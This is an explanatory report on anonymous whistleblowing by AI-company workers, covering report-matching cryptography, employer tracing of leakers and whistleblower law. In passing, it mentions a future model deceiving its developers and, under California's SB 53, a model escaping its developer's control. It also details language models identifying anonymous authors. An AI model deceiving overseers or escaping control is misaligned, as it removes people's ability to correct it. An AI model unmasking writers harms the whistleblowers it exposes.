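| Callisto | Which reports concern the same person, and when each user submits | A user and the database operator, who could count the reports about someone | A divided key, limits on guessing, invited users and human review |
| WhoToo | The total number of reports | More servers than the system tolerates, which can be set as high as a majority | Registration under real names, which the servers reveal after a match |
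| Secure allegation escrows | Sometimes, which reports match | A majority of the servers | Registration, and limits on which reports the servers can compare |
| Rendezvous Protocol | At least which reports have the same tag | A quorum of servers and the recipient, who could open a report early | Proof of employment, followed by human review |

### Is it better to trust one organisation or several?

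Rajan and colleagues did not accept that spreading authority among more organisations would make people trust a service more. In a later version of their paper, they argued that a group is harder to hold accountable than a single organisation, and that it is difficult to pay its members for taking part without gaining influence over them. They said Callisto had no ties to the people its users might accuse.

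Arun and colleagues had the opposite worry, that a powerful person might threaten or corrupt a single organisation, and that some victims might refuse to use a service they did not trust, which would keep others from finding a match. Both concerns are plausible. A survivor may find it easier to judge one nonprofit than a committee of seven, but an AI company with a large legal budget could pressure one small nonprofit more easily than seven organisations in different countries.

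The two sides also disagreed about registration. Rajan and colleagues thought registration would show the registering authority who was likely to use the service. Arun and colleagues wanted everyone to register in advance, perhaps when they joined a company, so that registering would not look suspicious.

Matching reports without trusting the people who run the service could work at a university. Kuykendall and colleagues describe a case in which the administration provides a list of students, who then receive their keys in sealed envelopes. Student boards, school services and outside advocacy groups would run the servers. At an AI company, the equivalent plan would require help from the employer, which its staff might want to report. A company that wanted to discourage reports could refuse to provide a list.

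The lab's employment proofs avoid this difficulty because workers can obtain them without their employer's cooperation. But the proofs are anonymous, so nobody can trace a fake report to a named person. They therefore can't discourage a dishonest manager from filing one through the threat of exposure, as WhoToo and the secure allegation escrows can. The lab's approach is probably still better for Nora, since a system that depends on her company's help might never exist.

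Workers who have already agreed on what to say, such as staff who want to publish an open letter, could use a simpler system. *SeCritMass* (Breuer, 2024) presents a petition that keeps every signature encrypted until enough people have signed. Everyone signs the same petition, so the system doesn't need to match different reports, but somebody has to write the petition first.

### Could secure hardware do the matching?

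The Applied Social Media Lab also explored trusted execution environments, which are protected areas inside a computer's processor. These areas encrypt the data they process so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. Intel and AMD both make processors with this feature.

Nora's device could check which program was running in the protected area before sending anything to it. The program would then compare reports and release only those that matched. In principle, it could compare the full text as well as the tags, so it might connect reports about different parts of the same problem, which the Rendezvous Protocol would miss if their tags differed.

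However, workers would have to trust the companies that make the processors, and some processors have had security flaws. Trapp suggests combining the Rendezvous Protocol with hardware from several manufacturers, so that a flaw in one company's processors would expose only some of the fragments. Arun and colleagues proposed a similar combination, with the hardware as a second defence if the people running most of the servers were dishonest.

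It is also difficult to change a system that is designed to resist interference. EConfidante, a 2018 design by Danny Harnik and two colleagues, combined secure hardware with a blockchain, a shared record that nobody can erase. Rajan and colleagues criticised the design because survivors would not have been able to delete their reports, and because it appeared to leave no room for a person to judge whether a match was genuine. They also thought a software update might make older reports impossible to match, although they were not certain they had understood this part of the design.

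Checking which program is running does not show that the program is any good. An expert would still have to check its code for mistakes, and most workers would have to rely on that expert's opinion.

### What can workers use now?

Workers can use the Safe, but nothing the Applied Social Media Lab has published suggests that they can yet use it with the Rendezvous Protocol. The lab announced its work on 4 May 2026 and described the employment checks as prototypes. The code is public and anyone can try a demonstration of the email proof, but much more work is needed before a service could safely handle a real report.

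The lab had planned to present the project at RightsCon, a human rights conference in Zambia. After the organisers cancelled the event, the lab released its code and articles online. The Applied Social Media Lab's *ASML's RightsCon 2026 Update* (2026) says the team had hoped to get advice about risks and usability at the session, and invites readers to send their ideas instead. It is sensible to ask for criticism at this stage, but workers should not treat the tools as finished.

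*Safe*, a Civic Tech Field Guide directory entry last updated in July 2026, lists the Safe as active but does not mention employment proofs or separate servers. For now, a worker waiting for a match relies on Psst's lawyers.

None of the other designs is ready for AI workers to use. Callisto created its system for survivors of sexual misconduct. Kuykendall and colleagues described WhoToo but left a trial implementation for future work, and Arun and colleagues tested a prototype of their design.

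There has been more progress on sending tips directly to journalists. Many newsrooms already use SecureDrop, a system for receiving anonymous tips. *The SecureDrop Protocol* (Berra, Linker and colleagues, 2026) presents a new version with end-to-end encryption, because the current design requires newsrooms to keep physical servers on their premises. GIJN reports that another Harvard group, the Public Interest Tech Lab, is adapting a secure survey tool to deliver leaks to journalists without storing them on a server. These systems can help hide a source, but they do not hold a tip until a colleague sends a similar one, so one worker still has to report first.

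### The trust that remains

Even a perfect version of the Rendezvous Protocol would depend on Nora's own device being secure. If somebody had installed spyware on her phone, they could read her report as she typed it. Rajan and colleagues say their system cannot protect a user whose computer an attacker has already compromised.

Nora would also have to trust the software that encrypts her report. The Safe runs in a web browser, which downloads the code from Psst's website. A dishonest employee or an intruder could replace that code with a version that secretly keeps a copy of the report. Publishing the code lets experts examine it, but Nora would still need a way to confirm that her browser had received the published version.

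Somebody must also choose the organisations that run the servers. Trapp says that they should be independent but does not name any. Nonprofits that support whistleblowers could be candidates, but several of them might share a funder or cloud company. Nora could easily count the servers, but she would find it much harder to learn whether their operators would resist pressure from one another or from her employer.

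After a match, the lawyer can read everything. Cryptography cannot stop the lawyer from giving bad advice or telling someone else about the report, and it cannot secure the lawyer's device, which holds the private key.

Finally, someone still has to decide whether the reports are true. Kuykendall and colleagues acknowledge that cryptography cannot prevent a false accusation, although their system would reveal who made it. Honest workers can also be wrong. If Nora and a colleague both reported the missing test without knowing that a third tester had found a fault in it, the servers would release both reports as designed.

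## Could the employer still find out who reported?

Nora's employer could identify her without decrypting anything. It probably knows who opened the test result, who complained about the safety report and which websites its laptops visited. It can also compare a leaked report with what its staff have written at work. If that fails, it may ask a court to order someone to name her.

### What work devices and networks record

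If Nora typed her report on a company laptop, monitoring software could record the words before her browser encrypted them. Her own phone is safer, but Psst warns that a workplace app on a personal device could also let an employer see what she is doing.

The network is a separate risk. If Nora sent an encrypted report over the office Wi-Fi, the company could not read it but could probably see which site her phone had contacted. Tor would hide the site but not the fact that she was using Tor. In 2013 a Harvard student used Tor to email a false bomb threat from the university's network. Investigators looked for people who had used Tor there at about that time and soon found him. AIWI therefore recommends a public network that the worker does not regularly use. It also suggests Tails, an operating system that runs from a memory stick and leaves almost no trace on the computer.

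Some technology companies have started to collect much more data about how their staff work. In April 2026 Meta told employees about the Model Capability Initiative, which recorded their keystrokes and mouse movements to teach AI models how people use computers. Toohey (2026) reports in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* that Meta said it did not use the data for any other purpose. After protests, it let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes or request an exemption.

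More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against Meta's employee tracking programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Then a Meta engineer discovered that people across the company could see the data, including private conversations. Meta suspended the programme in June (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*). It was still suspended two months later, and Meta said taking part would be optional if it returned. There is no sign that Meta used the data to look for whistleblowers. However, a record of keystrokes would include any report typed on a monitored computer, and a worker could not rely on the company to control who read it.

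OpenAI reportedly has a tool for finding leakers. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which relays a story in The Information, says that OpenAI's security team gives the tool news articles about the company. The tool searches internal documents, Slack messages and emails for the same information, then lists who had access to it. The story relies on one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone with the tool. Investigators could do the same search by hand, but a tool like this would make it easy enough to repeat for every article.

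An employer may also ask to see a personal phone. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, citing The Wall Street Journal, describes OpenAI's investigation of three safety staff it dismissed in October 2026. The company suspected a leak of design details after a September article about its Astra model. Its security team called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their phones, then to show their Signal chats. OpenAI suspected them of passing details to an outside researcher, partly through disappearing messages. The three deny breaking any rules. Signal's encryption protects messages as they travel between phones, but not from someone holding an unlocked phone.

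### Access logs and marked copies

Many document systems record who opens, downloads or prints each file. In 2017 The Intercept, a news site, received a classified US report about Russian hacking. A reporter showed a copy to officials, who noticed creases that suggested someone had printed it and carried it out of a secure building. Their agency's records showed that six people had printed the report. One of them, Reality Winner, had emailed the site from her work computer, apparently about a podcast. She later pleaded guilty and was sentenced to more than five years in prison.

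The published copy also contained tiny yellow dots, which many colour printers add to record their serial number and the time of printing. It is not clear whether investigators needed them.

A company can also mark copies deliberately. Elon Musk has written that Tesla once caught a leaker by sending staff copies of an email that looked identical but had different patterns of one or two spaces between sentences. With nine gaps there are 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns, enough to give each of 400 people a different copy. Retyping the email would remove the extra spaces, but the company could still trace the copy if it had also changed a few words in each one.

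Photographing a screen leaves no record of a download. A Harvard researcher told GIJN that Frances Haugen copied Facebook documents this way and uploaded the pictures to Google Drive. But a log may still show who opened a document, and a photograph can capture an identifying mark on the page.

According to GIJN, Mark MacGann said in a webinar on leaks that nobody could now repeat what he did in January 2022, when he carried two suitcases of hard drives, phones and papers about Uber to a reporter in a Geneva hotel. Jennifer Gibson of Psst thinks technology companies responded to Haugen's disclosures by locking down information and watching staff more closely. If so, a worker has less evidence, and fewer colleagues could have leaked each piece of it.

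An intermediary can reduce some of these risks by describing a document instead of passing on a copy. A journalist can also ask the company for comment without showing it the document. Even with both precautions, the source's name remains in the access log.

### How 400 suspects become one

Suppose Nora's colleague Ruth, who helped write the safety report, sends a regulator an anonymous report. It quotes a draft that included the missing test and describes a meeting where managers decided to remove the test. When the regulator asks the company about the draft and the meeting, the company can compare those details with its own records.

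| What the company checks | People who remain |
|---|---|
| Who had permission to open the draft | 400 |
| Who opened it | 40 |
| Who also attended the meeting | 8 |
| Who also objected to the change in writing | 1 |

Encryption does not stop an employer from identifying who wrote a report from the facts in it. The company found Ruth this way, even though she may have sent her report through Tor to a lawyer who does not know her name.

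The last step is weaker than it looks, because any of the eight could have sent the report or told somebody else about the meeting. Suppose the company rules out everyone outside the eight and considers Ruth five times as likely to have reported as each of the other seven, because she had objected. The chance that it was Ruth is then 5 ÷ (5 + 7), or about 42%. If the report's writing style were also four times as likely to come from Ruth as from any of the others, the chance would rise to 20 ÷ (20 + 7), or about 74%. Several weak clues can therefore produce a strong suspicion, and the company could still blame someone who reported nothing.

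Ruth could protect herself by leaving details out of her report. If she did not mention the meeting, 40 people would remain as possible sources. If she did not quote the draft either, the company would have to consider everyone who knew about the test. She could go further and only suggest that the regulator hold long conversations about medicines with the public chatbot. Any customer could have noticed the dangerous advice, so the suggestion would reveal very little about her. But the regulator would not learn from it that the company knew about the advice before the release.

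Her written objection is harder to deal with because she cannot take it back. But the same record might later help her show why the company punished her.

### Can an AI model recognise someone's writing?

People have long tried to identify authors by measuring features of their writing, such as word choice and punctuation. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) describes older methods that were more than 90% accurate with 50 possible authors and 25% accurate with 100,000. These methods typically needed several thousand words of text. The paper also notes that writing stored on an employer's device could serve as a sample for comparison.

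The newest language models can sometimes identify a writer from one short text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access, writing samples or list of candidates. Their largest test used 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. The conference never published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews.

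A list of candidates made it easier to identify who wrote a review. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, Fable 5.2's accuracy rose from 55% to 76% when Desai and colleagues gave it the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers. It could not have scored above 84%, because some reviewers had opted out of being listed.

Nora's chance of exposure could be higher or lower than 55%, depending on how much she has written publicly. Fable 5.2 identified 76% of the reviews by people it rated as very familiar, and none by people it rated as unknown. On Reddit, a discussion site, it named the account behind 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% of those by inactive users. A researcher with many papers and a popular blog is therefore much more exposed than a contractor who has never published anything.

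An employer has years of the writer's emails and a short list of suspects, so it may not need a model that can already recognize her. Desai and colleagues did not test that situation. Gloire and Mitra came closer in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), where they asked models to choose the author of a scientific text from a few candidates. The models were right 42% of the time, compared with 11% for human researchers. An AI company could also build its own tool without the safeguards that make some public models refuse to name a writer.

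The facts in a text can help identify its writer as much as its style can. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent summaries of what 338 people had posted on Hacker News, a technology forum, and let it search the web to identify them. It correctly identified 226 (67%), and about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search cost $1 to $4. The users had all linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, though the researchers removed these links before the test. People who do this are probably easier to find than someone who has tried to stay anonymous.

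AIWI advises workers to disguise their writing style by rewriting their questions with an open-source language model on their own computer. Running the model locally avoids sending the questions to a chatbot company, which in Nora's case could be her employer. Desai and colleagues found that rewriting helps, but not reliably. It reduced two models' accuracy in attributing private peer reviews from about 41% to 15%, but one model's accuracy on research papers fell only from 35% to 31%. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, also found that a model could make news articles harder to attribute when told which clues to remove.

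Rewriting a text doesn't change its subject, which can also help identify the writer. In a separate set of public reviews, Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who had cited their own work, compared with 17% of the rest. Nora would leave a similar clue if she described the test in the same detail as her internal notes. A shorter report should be harder to trace. Fable 5.2 matched 14% of stories under 500 words to the right author, compared with 43% of those over 4,000, although there were only about 30 stories in each group.

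A model's answer would be weak evidence that Nora wrote a report, but it could give her employer a reason to look at her access records or ask to see her phone.

### What does the submission software protect?

Submission software can limit what an intruder or the server's hosting company learns about a worker. Three tools are common among intermediaries and newsrooms. AIWI uses GlobaLeaks for Third Opinion. People can write to Gibson at Psst through her Hush Line page. Whistleblower Aid and many newsrooms use SecureDrop.

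| Software | What the server stores | Who can decrypt it | What the worker must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobaLeaks, as AIWI runs it | Encrypted questions and replies, but no email address | AIWI's staff, and the worker with her login code | Use Tor, keep the code and log in for replies |
| Hush Line | An encrypted message and any contact details she adds | The person she is writing to | Keep JavaScript on and leave contact details if she wants a reply |
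| SecureDrop | Encrypted messages and files | The organisation's staff, normally on an offline computer | Use Tor and keep a secret codename to read replies |

Hush Line is the easiest to use because a worker does not need to download anything or create an account. Hush Line's *Open Source Whistleblower Software Without Self-Hosting* suggests sending tips from a library or an internet café. The service hosts the tip lines itself but says it cannot read the messages.

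That promise depends on JavaScript, the code that web pages run in a browser. Hush Line's *Submit a message to Jennifer Gibson* tells users to enable JavaScript to get end-to-end encryption, which locks a message on the sender's device so that only the recipient can open it. Tor Browser's strictest security setting turns JavaScript off because malicious sites can use it to attack a computer. A very cautious worker might choose that setting and lose the encryption without realising it.

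SecureDrop works without JavaScript, and its server currently encrypts each message on arrival, so an intruder who controlled the server at that moment could read it. Berra and colleagues have proposed a new version that would encrypt messages on the source's device. AIWI encrypts its disks and the GlobaLeaks database, which protects stored messages if somebody takes the server. That alone would not stop an intruder from reading messages on a running server.

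AIWI says outside experts regularly audit GlobaLeaks and try to break into it. AIWI runs the software on its own dedicated server in Germany and separates trusted from untrusted work on its staff's computers. But it does not guarantee anonymity, and it warns that many of the risks are on the user's side.

In 2013, University of Washington researchers and the security expert Bruce Schneier audited DeadDrop, which later became SecureDrop, and concluded that it was not ready for ordinary sources who faced attackers with a government's resources. Developers have changed it a great deal since then. Even a good audit covers only one version of the software, and it may not cover how a particular nonprofit has set it up.

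### What does legal privilege cover?

A court may order an intermediary to hand over its records, however good its software is. A US company that wants to identify an unknown leaker can sue a "John Doe" and then ask for a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, against somebody who might know the leaker's name. Many US courts require the company to show a plausible case before it can unmask an anonymous speaker.

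If the recipient is a lawyer, the main defence is legal privilege. In the US it usually begins when someone speaks to a lawyer in confidence to get legal advice, even if the lawyer later turns down the case. Nora's first call with a lawyer at The Signals Network could therefore be privileged, although the group would not represent her until both sides signed a retainer. It might be harder to claim privilege for a message sent to a general inbox that non-lawyers read.

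Privilege can cover an anonymous client, because it protects what the client and lawyer tell each other. Psst says it asks even anonymous depositors for contact details partly to ensure privilege when its lawyers get in touch. That is Psst's view of the law, but a court would decide whether a particular deposit was a request for legal advice. The argument for privilege would probably be weakest if Nora stored her report privately, because that option does not require her to ask for advice.

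A client's name usually has less protection than what the client tells the lawyer. US courts make an exception when the name would reveal what the client had confided. In *Baird v. Koerner* (1960), a federal appeals court let a lawyer refuse to name clients for whom he had sent an anonymous payment to the tax authority, because naming them would have amounted to revealing that they owed tax.

The worker is safer if the lawyer doesn't know their name, but even an anonymous email address can be traced to its owner. Psst suggests Proton, a Swiss provider of encrypted email. In 2021, Proton obeyed an order from the Swiss authorities to record a French climate activist's IP address and give it to them. The order was part of a criminal investigation, and a private employer would find it harder to get one.

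### Facts, waiver and exceptions

Privilege protects what a client and lawyer tell each other, but it doesn't protect the underlying facts. If Nora tells her lawyer about the test, her company generally cannot make either of them reveal what they discussed. But if she has to testify and the company's lawyers ask whether she saw the result, she cannot refuse to answer just because she has told her lawyer about it. The same is true if they ask whether she contacted a journalist, although other laws might protect her from that question.

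Similarly, an internal test result does not become privileged when Nora sends it to a lawyer, because it existed before she asked for advice. If she copied it from her employer, she may also have breached a confidentiality agreement. Hush Line therefore advises people not to take confidential information from work before speaking to a lawyer.

Nora can lose, or waive, privilege by sharing her lawyer's advice with other people or by writing to her lawyer on her employer's device or account. In *Holmes v. Petrovich*, in 2011, a California appeals court ruled that an assistant's emails to her lawyer were not privileged because she had sent them from her work account, which company policy said the employer might monitor. But in *Stengart v. Loving Care*, in 2010, the New Jersey Supreme Court protected emails that a worker had sent to her lawyer from a company laptop through her personal account.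 Nora can avoid depending on which approach her local court would follow by using her own device and account.

Two workers matched in the Safe may decide to share a lawyer. Attorney-client privilege would usually prevent the company from obtaining their joint conversations with that lawyer. But if the two later sued each other, either could generally use those conversations as evidence.

Privilege also has an exception for clients who use a lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. Nora can safely ask whether it would be legal to copy the test result, but she might lose the protection if she asked for help to steal it and hide the evidence.

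### Intermediaries without lawyers, and journalists

AIWI's staff do not act as Nora's lawyers when they help her with a question for Third Opinion, so she should not expect privilege to cover the exchange. Her protection comes from how little information AIWI holds. If she follows its instructions, the server contains no name, email address or confidential information, and AIWI deletes inactive conversations. However, a court order could require AIWI to keep whatever it had not yet deleted.

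Psst holds more, including full reports, the key to decrypt them and the tags it leaves unencrypted. It says it will not willingly hand over deposits and will fight any attempt to force it. If it lost that fight, encryption would not help Nora much, because a court could order the people who have the key to decrypt her report.

Journalists can rely on a different kind of protection, as in a US case that closely resembles Nora's situation. In 2004 Apple sued unknown people who had leaked details of an unreleased product to two websites. It tried to get their names from the publishers and from one site's email provider. A California appeals court blocked both attempts in 2006, in *O'Grady v. Superior Court*. It ruled that the state's shield law, which protects journalists from having to name their sources, covered online publishers too. Apple could still search its own records and question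 its own staff.

A journalist's protection is less certain than a lawyer's. Judith Miller of The New York Times spent 85 days in jail in 2005 for refusing to testify about a source in a federal investigation. It is also mainly the journalist who decides whether to stay silent, whereas a lawyer needs the client's permission to give up privilege. A source has some remedy if a newspaper breaks a promise of confidentiality, but only after being named. Dan Cohen, a political consultant, lost his job after two newspapers promised him confidentiality and then printed his name. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that the First Amendment did not prevent him from suing them.

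### The US, the UK and Germany

| Country | Lawyers | Journalists | How an employer might seek a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Privilege covers confidential communications for legal advice | Most states have shield laws, but there is no general federal one | A lawsuit against an unknown person, followed by a subpoena |
| UK | Privilege covers legal advice, and some wider communications when a lawsuit is likely | A court can order disclosure only if it is necessary for justice, national security or preventing disorder or crime | In England, an order against a third party that became involved in the wrongdoing, even innocently |
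| Germany | Lawyers must keep secret almost everything they learn about a client, and breaking that duty can be a crime | Journalists can generally refuse to identify sources in court | More limited, because civil courts do not allow broad searches for evidence before trial |

UK judges have some discretion over when disclosure is necessary, so a journalist there cannot rule out being ordered to name a source. In 1989, a trainee reporter named William Goodwin received leaked information about a company's finances. English courts ordered him to name his source, and he refused. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1996, more than six years after the case began, that the order had violated his freedom of expression.

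German lawyers have a broader duty of secrecy, which can cover even the fact that someone is a client. But it does not protect every file in a law firm. In 2018 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to stop prosecutors from examining files they had taken from the Munich office of Jones Day, the firm Volkswagen had hired to investigate its diesel emissions scandal.

AIWI's server is in Germany, so a US employer might need a German court's help to get records from it. The server's location would not give AIWI the legal protection that a lawyer or journalist has. It may also matter less than who controls the server, because a US court can order people within its jurisdiction to produce records they keep abroad.

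## Does the law protect a worker who reports through a third party?

If Nora's employer works out that she reported the missing test, it may want to dismiss her. Whether it can legally do so depends on what she reported and to whom. Many whistleblower laws protect reports to a government agency or a manager, but few protect reports made only to a nonprofit.

The US has no general whistleblower law for private-sector workers. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the research institute behind Bullock and Arnold's article, describes a patchwork of state laws and of federal laws on particular subjects, such as railway safety and food. Courts in many states also stop employers from firing people for reasons that violate a clearly established public policy. LawAI notes that even a lawyer may struggle to predict whether a court would apply that rule to a particular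 worker.

### The four parts of the test

A protected disclosure is a report that a statute shields from retaliation. It usually has to pass a test with four parts:

1. The statute must cover the person. Some laws protect only employees, while others include contractors or former staff.
2. The statute must cover the subject, such as a breach of the law or a danger to the public.
3. The worker must reasonably believe what she reports. She does not have to be right.
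4. The worker must tell a recipient the statute names, usually an agency or somebody at the company with authority over the problem.

Suppose Nora works in California and reasonably believes that the safety report deceives customers in breach of consumer law. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects her for telling the state attorney general or her manager, but not for telling AIWI, because AIWI is neither a government agency nor part of her company.

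An intermediary can still help a worker reach a recipient to whom reports are protected. If one of Psst's lawyers sends her report to the attorney general on her behalf, she has a good argument that she has told an agency. Her argument would be weaker if a nonprofit that did not represent her passed on her information without naming her.

Section 1102.5 also covers a worker whose employer believes she has told an agency or might tell one. If Nora's company learned about her deposit in the Safe and fired her to stop her from going to the attorney general, she could rely on that rule. So could one of Ruth's colleagues in California, if the company fired that colleague in the mistaken belief that he or she had made Ruth's report to the regulator.

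Nora may need to show why her belief was reasonable. A court would look at what she knew, so she could still meet this requirement if a third tester had found a fault in her test without telling her. An answer from Third Opinion might help her prove that she had taken care. But if the expert had told her the result was probably a fluke, the answer could hurt her case, since she could not count on legal privilege to keep it out of court.

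### Digital Realty v. Somers

Paul Somers, a vice president at the data centre company Digital Realty, told senior managers that he suspected breaches of securities law. The company fired him soon afterwards. Somers sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, which bans retaliation against people who report such breaches, but he had never reported his suspicions to the SEC.

In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect Somers, who had reported his concerns only within his company. The Act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC. Somers pointed out that another part of the Act covers reports protected by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, including internal ones. The Court held that he still had to meet the definition. He could have brought his claim if he had sent the SEC the same complaint before he lost his job.

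Sarbanes-Oxley does protect workers at publicly traded companies who report internally, but they must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days, and Somers had not done so. Dodd-Frank generally allows at least three years, lets workers go straight to court, and doubles their back pay. A worker who lost $300,000 in wages could recover that amount under Sarbanes-Oxley and $600,000 under Dodd-Frank, before interest and costs.

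A worker who leaves a securities complaint in the Safe and waits for a match is in much the same position as Somers. If her employer fires her during the wait, she cannot gain Dodd-Frank's protection by writing to the SEC afterwards, because the SEC's rules require her to report before the retaliation.

### California and New York

LawAI calls section 1102.5 the most important existing protection for workers at the leading AI companies, because most of those companies are headquartered in California. It covers reports of breaches of any local, state or federal law or regulation. The California Supreme Court has held that it protects someone who reports a breach the recipient already knows about. This helps matched workers, since the second to report a breach to an agency is still protected if the first has already reported it.

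But section 1102.5 does not cover a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 fills part of this gap for "covered employees", who work on critical safety risks. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The report must concern a breach of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must meet a high threshold for harm and arise in one of a few ways: a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes its developer's control, or carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. Bad advice about medicines fits none of these well. LawAI criticized an early draft for a similar gap, using the example of a model that helps terrorists build conventional explosives. The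 final law lowered the draft's threshold from 100 people to 50 but kept a short list of causes.

SB 53 also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Nora's omitted test concerns a different kind of risk, so section 1102.5 would probably protect her better if she could identify another law the company had broken.

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects a worker who reports a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if she does not identify a violation of law. It also covers former employees and individual contractors. Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among the states, but LawAI points to a similar standard in Illinois.

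New York's law has a drawback for a worker who wants to stay anonymous, because she must usually make a good-faith effort to notify her employer before telling a public body. Exceptions apply when, for example, the danger is imminent and serious, or she reasonably expects the employer to destroy evidence. Nora could argue that the first exception applies because people are already relying on the chatbot's advice, but she would want a lawyer's opinion before skipping the notice.

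| Law | Who it covers | What the report must concern | Who must receive it | Is telling only a nonprofit enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Employees | A breach of any law or regulation | An agency, or someone at the company with authority | No |
| California, SB 53 | Employees who work on critical safety risks | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with authority | No |
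| New York, section 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger | A supervisor or public body | No |
| Dodd-Frank | Individuals who report to the SEC in writing | A possible breach of securities law | The SEC | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Employees of public companies and some of their contractors | Certain frauds and breaches of SEC rules | A federal agency, Congress or a supervisor | No |
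| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, volunteers, job applicants and others | A breach of EU law in listed areas | The employer or an authority, or the public in limited cases | Only under the rules for public disclosure |

### Anonymous tips and rewards

Nora may be able to frame her concern as a securities matter. If her company told investors that the chatbot had passed its safety tests, the omitted result could suggest that it misled them. The ban on securities fraud covers both public companies and private companies that sell shares. She would need evidence of what the company told investors, because a misleading report to customers does not automatically break securities law.

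The SEC accepts anonymous tips from anyone, but a person who wants to stay anonymous and remain eligible for a reward must use a lawyer. The process works like this:

1. The worker signs the SEC's form, and the lawyer checks her identity.
2. The lawyer keeps the signed form and sends the SEC a version without her name.
3. SEC staff ask any questions through the lawyer.
4. If she qualifies for a reward, she reveals her identity to the SEC before it pays her.

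The signed form also addresses Transparency International's concern that anonymous reporting leaves no document connecting the worker to the disclosure. If the employer retaliates, she can use the form to prove that she made the report and when. She would still have to show that the employer knew or suspected the report was hers.

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their tips lead to successful cases with penalties of more than $1 million. According to Bullock and Arnold, it awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people between 2012 and mid-2025, or about $5 million each on average. The agency receives so many tips that very few people who send one can expect any money.

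When a worker reports through an intermediary, legal protection can depend on who files the tip. Under the SEC's rules, only an individual can be a whistleblower, so if a nonprofit submits the worker's information as its own, the worker may get neither the reward nor Dodd-Frank's protection. Two workers matched by an intermediary can file together, but they would share one reward.

As with the False Claims Act, a worker who waits for a match could lose her reward, because the SEC pays for original information. A worker who reports internally first keeps her original date if she takes the same information to the SEC within 120 days. This rule also covers reports to Congress and other authorities, but not a deposit with a nonprofit.

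US labour law might also protect matched workers. It covers most employees who act together to improve their working conditions, even when they speak to outsiders, but it offers much less protection for complaints about a product. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes. The technicians were in a dispute over their contract, but the leaflets did not mention it. Testers who protested against pressure to hide their results could argue that they were complaining about their working conditions. They would have a weaker case if they complained only about the chatbot's answers.

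### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

US senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, have proposed a federal law for AI workers. It would protect current and former employees who disclose breaches of law or a failure to respond to substantial dangers from AI, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). In Whistleblower Network News' *Senator*, Grassley lists the recipients of these disclosures as Congress, a federal agency or a supervisor.

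According to Congress.wiki, a worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could sue in federal court if the department did not act. She could win back her job and receive double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

The bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Federal employees already have a similar protection. One of them, Teresa Chambers, lost her job as chief of the US Park Police after she told a newspaper that staff shortages were putting the public at risk. In her case, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be, but did not require a catastrophe.

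Nora's concern could meet that standard because the advice is dangerous and people are using the chatbot now. Her case that harm is likely would depend on her test, and would be much stronger with 2,000 conversations than with 20. A researcher who feared that a future model might deceive its developers would find the standard harder to meet. Bullock and Arnold expect that the bill would not protect reports of highly speculative harms.

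They also expect that the bill would not cover disclosures to the media or watchdog groups about dangers. Chambers could rely on a law that protects many disclosures to the press, but this bill would not give AI workers that protection. It also would not protect a report that went only to an intermediary. The Office of Senator Chuck Grassley nevertheless lists Psst and The Signals Network as supporters. The bill would still help their clients, because their lawyers could direct a report to an agency that the law recognised.

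### The defence bill and a rival draft

The bill was still with a Senate committee in June 2026, more than a year after its introduction, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a summary on a site that tracks legislation. That month the two senators tried a faster route by submitting nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment would also cover contractors.

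The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists the proposal as amendment 6115, one of hundreds to the same bill, and notes that the Senate "ordered [it] to lie on the table". This meant senators could take it up later, not that they had voted for it.

On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a version of the defence bill that negotiators had agreed on. The House text from the same day, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has nine divisions, none with a title that mentions AI or whistleblowers. Its parts on procurement and research contain no AI whistleblower section. The negotiators may still have kept the amendment, because employment protections would fit more naturally in a later part, such as the division called "Other Matters". Even if they did, it was not yet law on 8 December,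 and AI workers still had to rely on older statutes.

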